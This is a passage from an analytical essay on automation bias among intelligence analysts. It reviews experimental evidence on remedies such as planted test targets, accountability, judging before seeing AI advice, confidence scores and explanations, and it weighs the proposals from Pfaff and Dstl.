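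An intelligence agency learns about false flags from its software much more often than about the software's misses, so a course based on known failures would teach analysts to check flags and might leave them just as likely to overlook an unmarked launcher. But an agency can create misses by taking an image of a confirmed launcher, deleting the box the software drew around it and slipping the image into an analyst's ordinary work.

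An agency that showed analysts an aid's mistakes to make them more careful would probably have to keep doing so. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), gave 88 students a diagnostic aid that made a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. For half of them, it had also made one at the start. Only 2 of these 44 students followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. But most of that difference came from students for whom the aid had made only five correct diagnoses before the final one. Among those who had seen 20 correct diagnoses, 2 of the 22 who had seen the early mistake followed the final one, compared with 3 of the 22 who had not, so there is little evidence that the protection lasted for the full two hours.

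If an analyst reads 240 images a day and 1 in 10,000 contains a launcher, she will see a real one about every 42 working days. If her office plants one unmarked launcher a day, she has a reason to search the unmarked images, and the office can measure how many launchers she misses. It has to tell her about each planted launcher before she reports it. Because the planted launchers will look like ones the agency has already found, they can't teach her to recognise a new kind of camouflage.

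Catching errors is harder to practice in all-source analysis. An office could give analysts a machine summary that omits a decisive report from an old case, but experienced analysts may remember how the case ended.

Recent work has not settled how much training helps. The trained physicians in the ChatGPT trial still did worse when the advice contained errors. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* reports more encouraging results, but the cadets' training was not randomly assigned.

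### Answering for the result

People who expect to justify a decision may look at more of the evidence before making it. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer omission and commission errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

In another experiment, reported in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was reliable either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but only if they were not accountable for their performance.

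Mosier and colleagues found that extra accountability did not significantly help professional pilots. Perhaps pilots already feel answerable for their flights, whereas students in a laboratory have little at stake until somebody asks them to explain themselves. If so, analysts may also gain little, since they already defend their reports to managers.

Accountability may also help less when analysts know their audience. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) cites a review of general research on accountability, which found that the benefits were usually greatest when people knew before deciding that they would have to justify themselves, but did not know their audience. Wilkins points out that people at work usually do. An analyst who knows that her supervisor expects an attack may prepare to defend that conclusion instead of questioning the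 software that supports it. Wilkins also found only two published studies of accountability with automation, and no evidence on how long the effect lasts.

An agency can hold an analyst accountable for accuracy only if it knows the correct answer. It knows the answer for planted launchers, and will eventually know it for many short-term forecasts. In other cases it can only hold her accountable for how she worked, and a record of that can mislead. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, 11 students followed the final wrong diagnosis. Five of them had opened every reading they needed to disprove it, so an inspector with only a log of their clicks would have found no fault. Four of those five seem to have looked at the readings without properly taking them in.

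Accountability could even increase automation bias if analysts had to write a justification for rejecting the software's label but not for accepting it, because accepting it would then be less work. In *Bias in the Loop*, some participants had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged an AI error. They made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who didn't have to.

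### Judging before seeing the advice

People who reach their own answer before seeing the machine's have something to compare it with. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this approach and two others, delaying the advice and showing it only on request. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others.

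Swaroop's experiment with timers also suggests that it matters whether people make their own judgment before or after seeing the AI's answer. But some of the trainee radiologists who judged first still deferred to the AI afterwards, so judging first only partly protects against automation bias.

An imagery office may not have time for analysts to search every image before seeing the boxes the software draws, since the software would then save them no time. But if an analyst gets only the flagged images, she already knows the software detected something in each one. One compromise is to mix 50 flagged images with 50 unflagged ones chosen at random and hide the boxes until she has given her answer. At two minutes per image, this takes three hours and 20 minutes, and she might find something the software missed.

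The remedy suits written analysis better. Before opening a model's draft, an analyst can spend 15 minutes writing down her main judgment and the alternatives she would consider. Comparing her notes with the draft could reveal a hypothesis the model left out.

Writing down her own judgment first can also make an analyst more stubborn. Romeo and Conti describe research suggesting that people who are very confident in their own judgment may rely too much on a model that agrees with them and too little on one that doesn't. In 1973, Israeli analysts dismissed signs of an attack partly because they had already made a firm judgment. If an adversary is encouraging what an analyst already believes, writing that belief down first may strengthen her attachment to the wrong answer.

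### Confidence scores

A confidence score can show an analyst which outputs most need checking. For this to work, the score has to be calibrated, meaning that the tool is right in about 90% of the cases it scores at 90%. The traffic lights in the follow-up to the ChatGPT trial may have helped physicians in this way.

A score that was calibrated in testing can be badly wrong in use. Suppose a supplier tests software on a set of images, half of which contain a launcher, and finds that 90% of the images scored at 90% do contain one. The odds of a launcher were 1 to 1 before the score and 9 to 1 after it, so a score of 90% multiplies the odds by nine. If only 1 in 100 of the agency's images contains a launcher, the odds start at 1 to 99. The same score raises them to 9 to 99, which is a probability of about 8%. The supplier can correct the score if the agency knows how common the target is in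 its images, but the agency often doesn't.

An adversary can exploit even a well-calibrated score. Suppose software labels 9,000 of 10,000 images empty with high confidence, and the other 1,000 contain nine of the ten launchers. An analyst who reads only those 1,000 can find nine launchers with a tenth of the work. If the adversary then finds a camouflage that makes the software label images of launchers empty with the same confidence, all ten launchers will be among the images she skips. The software will still be right about 99.9% of the images it labels this way, so its overall calibration will look excellent.

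The physicians' traffic light averaged ratings from three models, and an agency could do the same. Averaging would help if the adversary had fooled only one model. But if all three are given the same forged document, they may all rate it highly.

### Explanations

Explanations of an AI's reasoning don't always help people notice when that reasoning is bad. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians on written cases. Their accuracy was 73% without AI and fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. When the predictions came with explanations, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

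In their 2025 review, Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations can make people more willing to accept a system without improving their decisions. Both very technical and simplistic explanations can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Putting more effort into checking made people less likely to accept wrong recommendations. Romeo and Conti therefore recommend explanations that encourage people to verify the answer.

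That advice works when the user has separate evidence, as the physicians did in the radiology experiment where explanations helped them catch a language model's errors. It is less useful against deception. If software marks a wooden decoy as a launcher and explains that it recognised the launch tubes and the shape of the cab, the explanation is accurate, and an analyst who checks the image will find both. She would benefit more from learning that the heat sensor had found nothing. More detailed information removed the Israeli personnel's preference for human sources, but it may not have made them better at recognising bad targets.

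### Proposals for intelligence agencies

Debora Pfaff makes five recommendations in a June 2026 essay in the CIA's journal. She reports no trials of them, so the case for them rests on argument and on experiments with similar remedies.

| Pfaff's recommendation | Closest evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Separate the AI's contributions from the analyst's and describe the prompts | Wrong advice harmed physicians to a similar extent whether they thought it came from an AI or a person | A label gives nobody a reason to check |
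| Require dissent, devil's advocacy and other structured methods | Making people think first reduced over-reliance | Takes time, and the critic may be reading the same machine summary |
| Use several AI models together with human judgment | Physicians did better with ratings averaged from three models | The models may share the same errors |
| Teach analysts about AI's limitations | Seeing failures helped more than hearing about them | The agency has to obtain or create realistic failures |
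| Keep audit logs, validate outputs and review mistakes | Accountability helped students but had no significant effect on pilots | The agency has to discover the mistakes |

The first recommendation, naming the model in each draft, may help reviewers more than the analyst. If two agencies reach the same conclusion and both drafts name the same model, a supervisor can see that their agreement may not be independent. The fourth, training, has the best experimental support, but only if it includes practice. A lecture on hallucinations and overconfidence would only warn analysts, as Bahner and colleagues did with some of their students.

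A 2023 guide from Britain's Dstl sets out eight principles, based on observing and talking to analysts and on Dstl's own attempts to evaluate AI. Its recommendations include letting analysts help define how to measure a system's success, asking in advance what could make it fail, and trying it out in real working conditions. These are sensible ways to find problems that laboratory studies would miss, but Dstl does not test whether they reduce automation bias.

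One suggestion, a questionnaire about workload, would probably not detect automation bias. Students in Skitka's experiment found the session equally difficult whether or not they had an automated aid, but those with the aid missed far more of the events it failed to announce. A questionnaire could still show that a tool is making analysts' work harder.

Dstl also doubts that research on bias helps much when nobody knows the right answer. In its example, a sailor looking for a secret beach lands in the wrong place. His boss tells him so afterwards and recommends more sleep and better glasses, but the sailor still doesn't know how to reach the right beach. This objection is strong for questions such as a country's foreign policy in ten years, but much weaker for imagery, because an office that plants a launcher in the imagery knows where it is.

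### The cost of too much doubt

Dstl warns that a poor use of psychology can replace an analyst's healthy scepticism with "overwhelming self-doubt". Warnings about machines can do similar damage by making people reject good advice. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting a right answer produces an error just as surely as accepting a wrong one. If *e* is the machine error rate, a warning reduces the total number of errors only if

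*e* × (fall in following wrong advice) > (1 − *e*) × (fall in following right advice)

Suppose a warning makes analysts 20 percentage points less likely to follow wrong advice and 5 points less likely to follow right advice. If the tool is wrong in 30 of 100 cases, the warning prevents 6 errors and causes 3.5. If the tool is wrong in only 5 of 100, it prevents 1 error and causes 4.75. A warning that works in an experiment with many planted errors could therefore cause more errors than it prevents in an office with an accurate tool. The office might still want the warning if it prevents a missed launcher and causes a few false reports.

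Doubt can also outlast the failure that caused it. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, students who saw the aid fail early still trusted it less than the other students did, even after it had been right 15 times in a row. Two of the five breast-imaging specialists who studied altered mammograms became worse at recognising genuine ones. Dstl says expensive systems lie unused around the world because people don't trust them.

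But scepticism doesn't always have this drawback. In *Bias in the Loop*, participants who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall. The students who trusted the aid less after an early failure checked 97% of the readings they needed to verify its correct diagnoses, compared with 92% for the others, and did not take significantly longer. Checking lets people reject wrong advice without rejecting right advice, so agencies should judge training by how well analysts check a tool rather than how much they distrust it.
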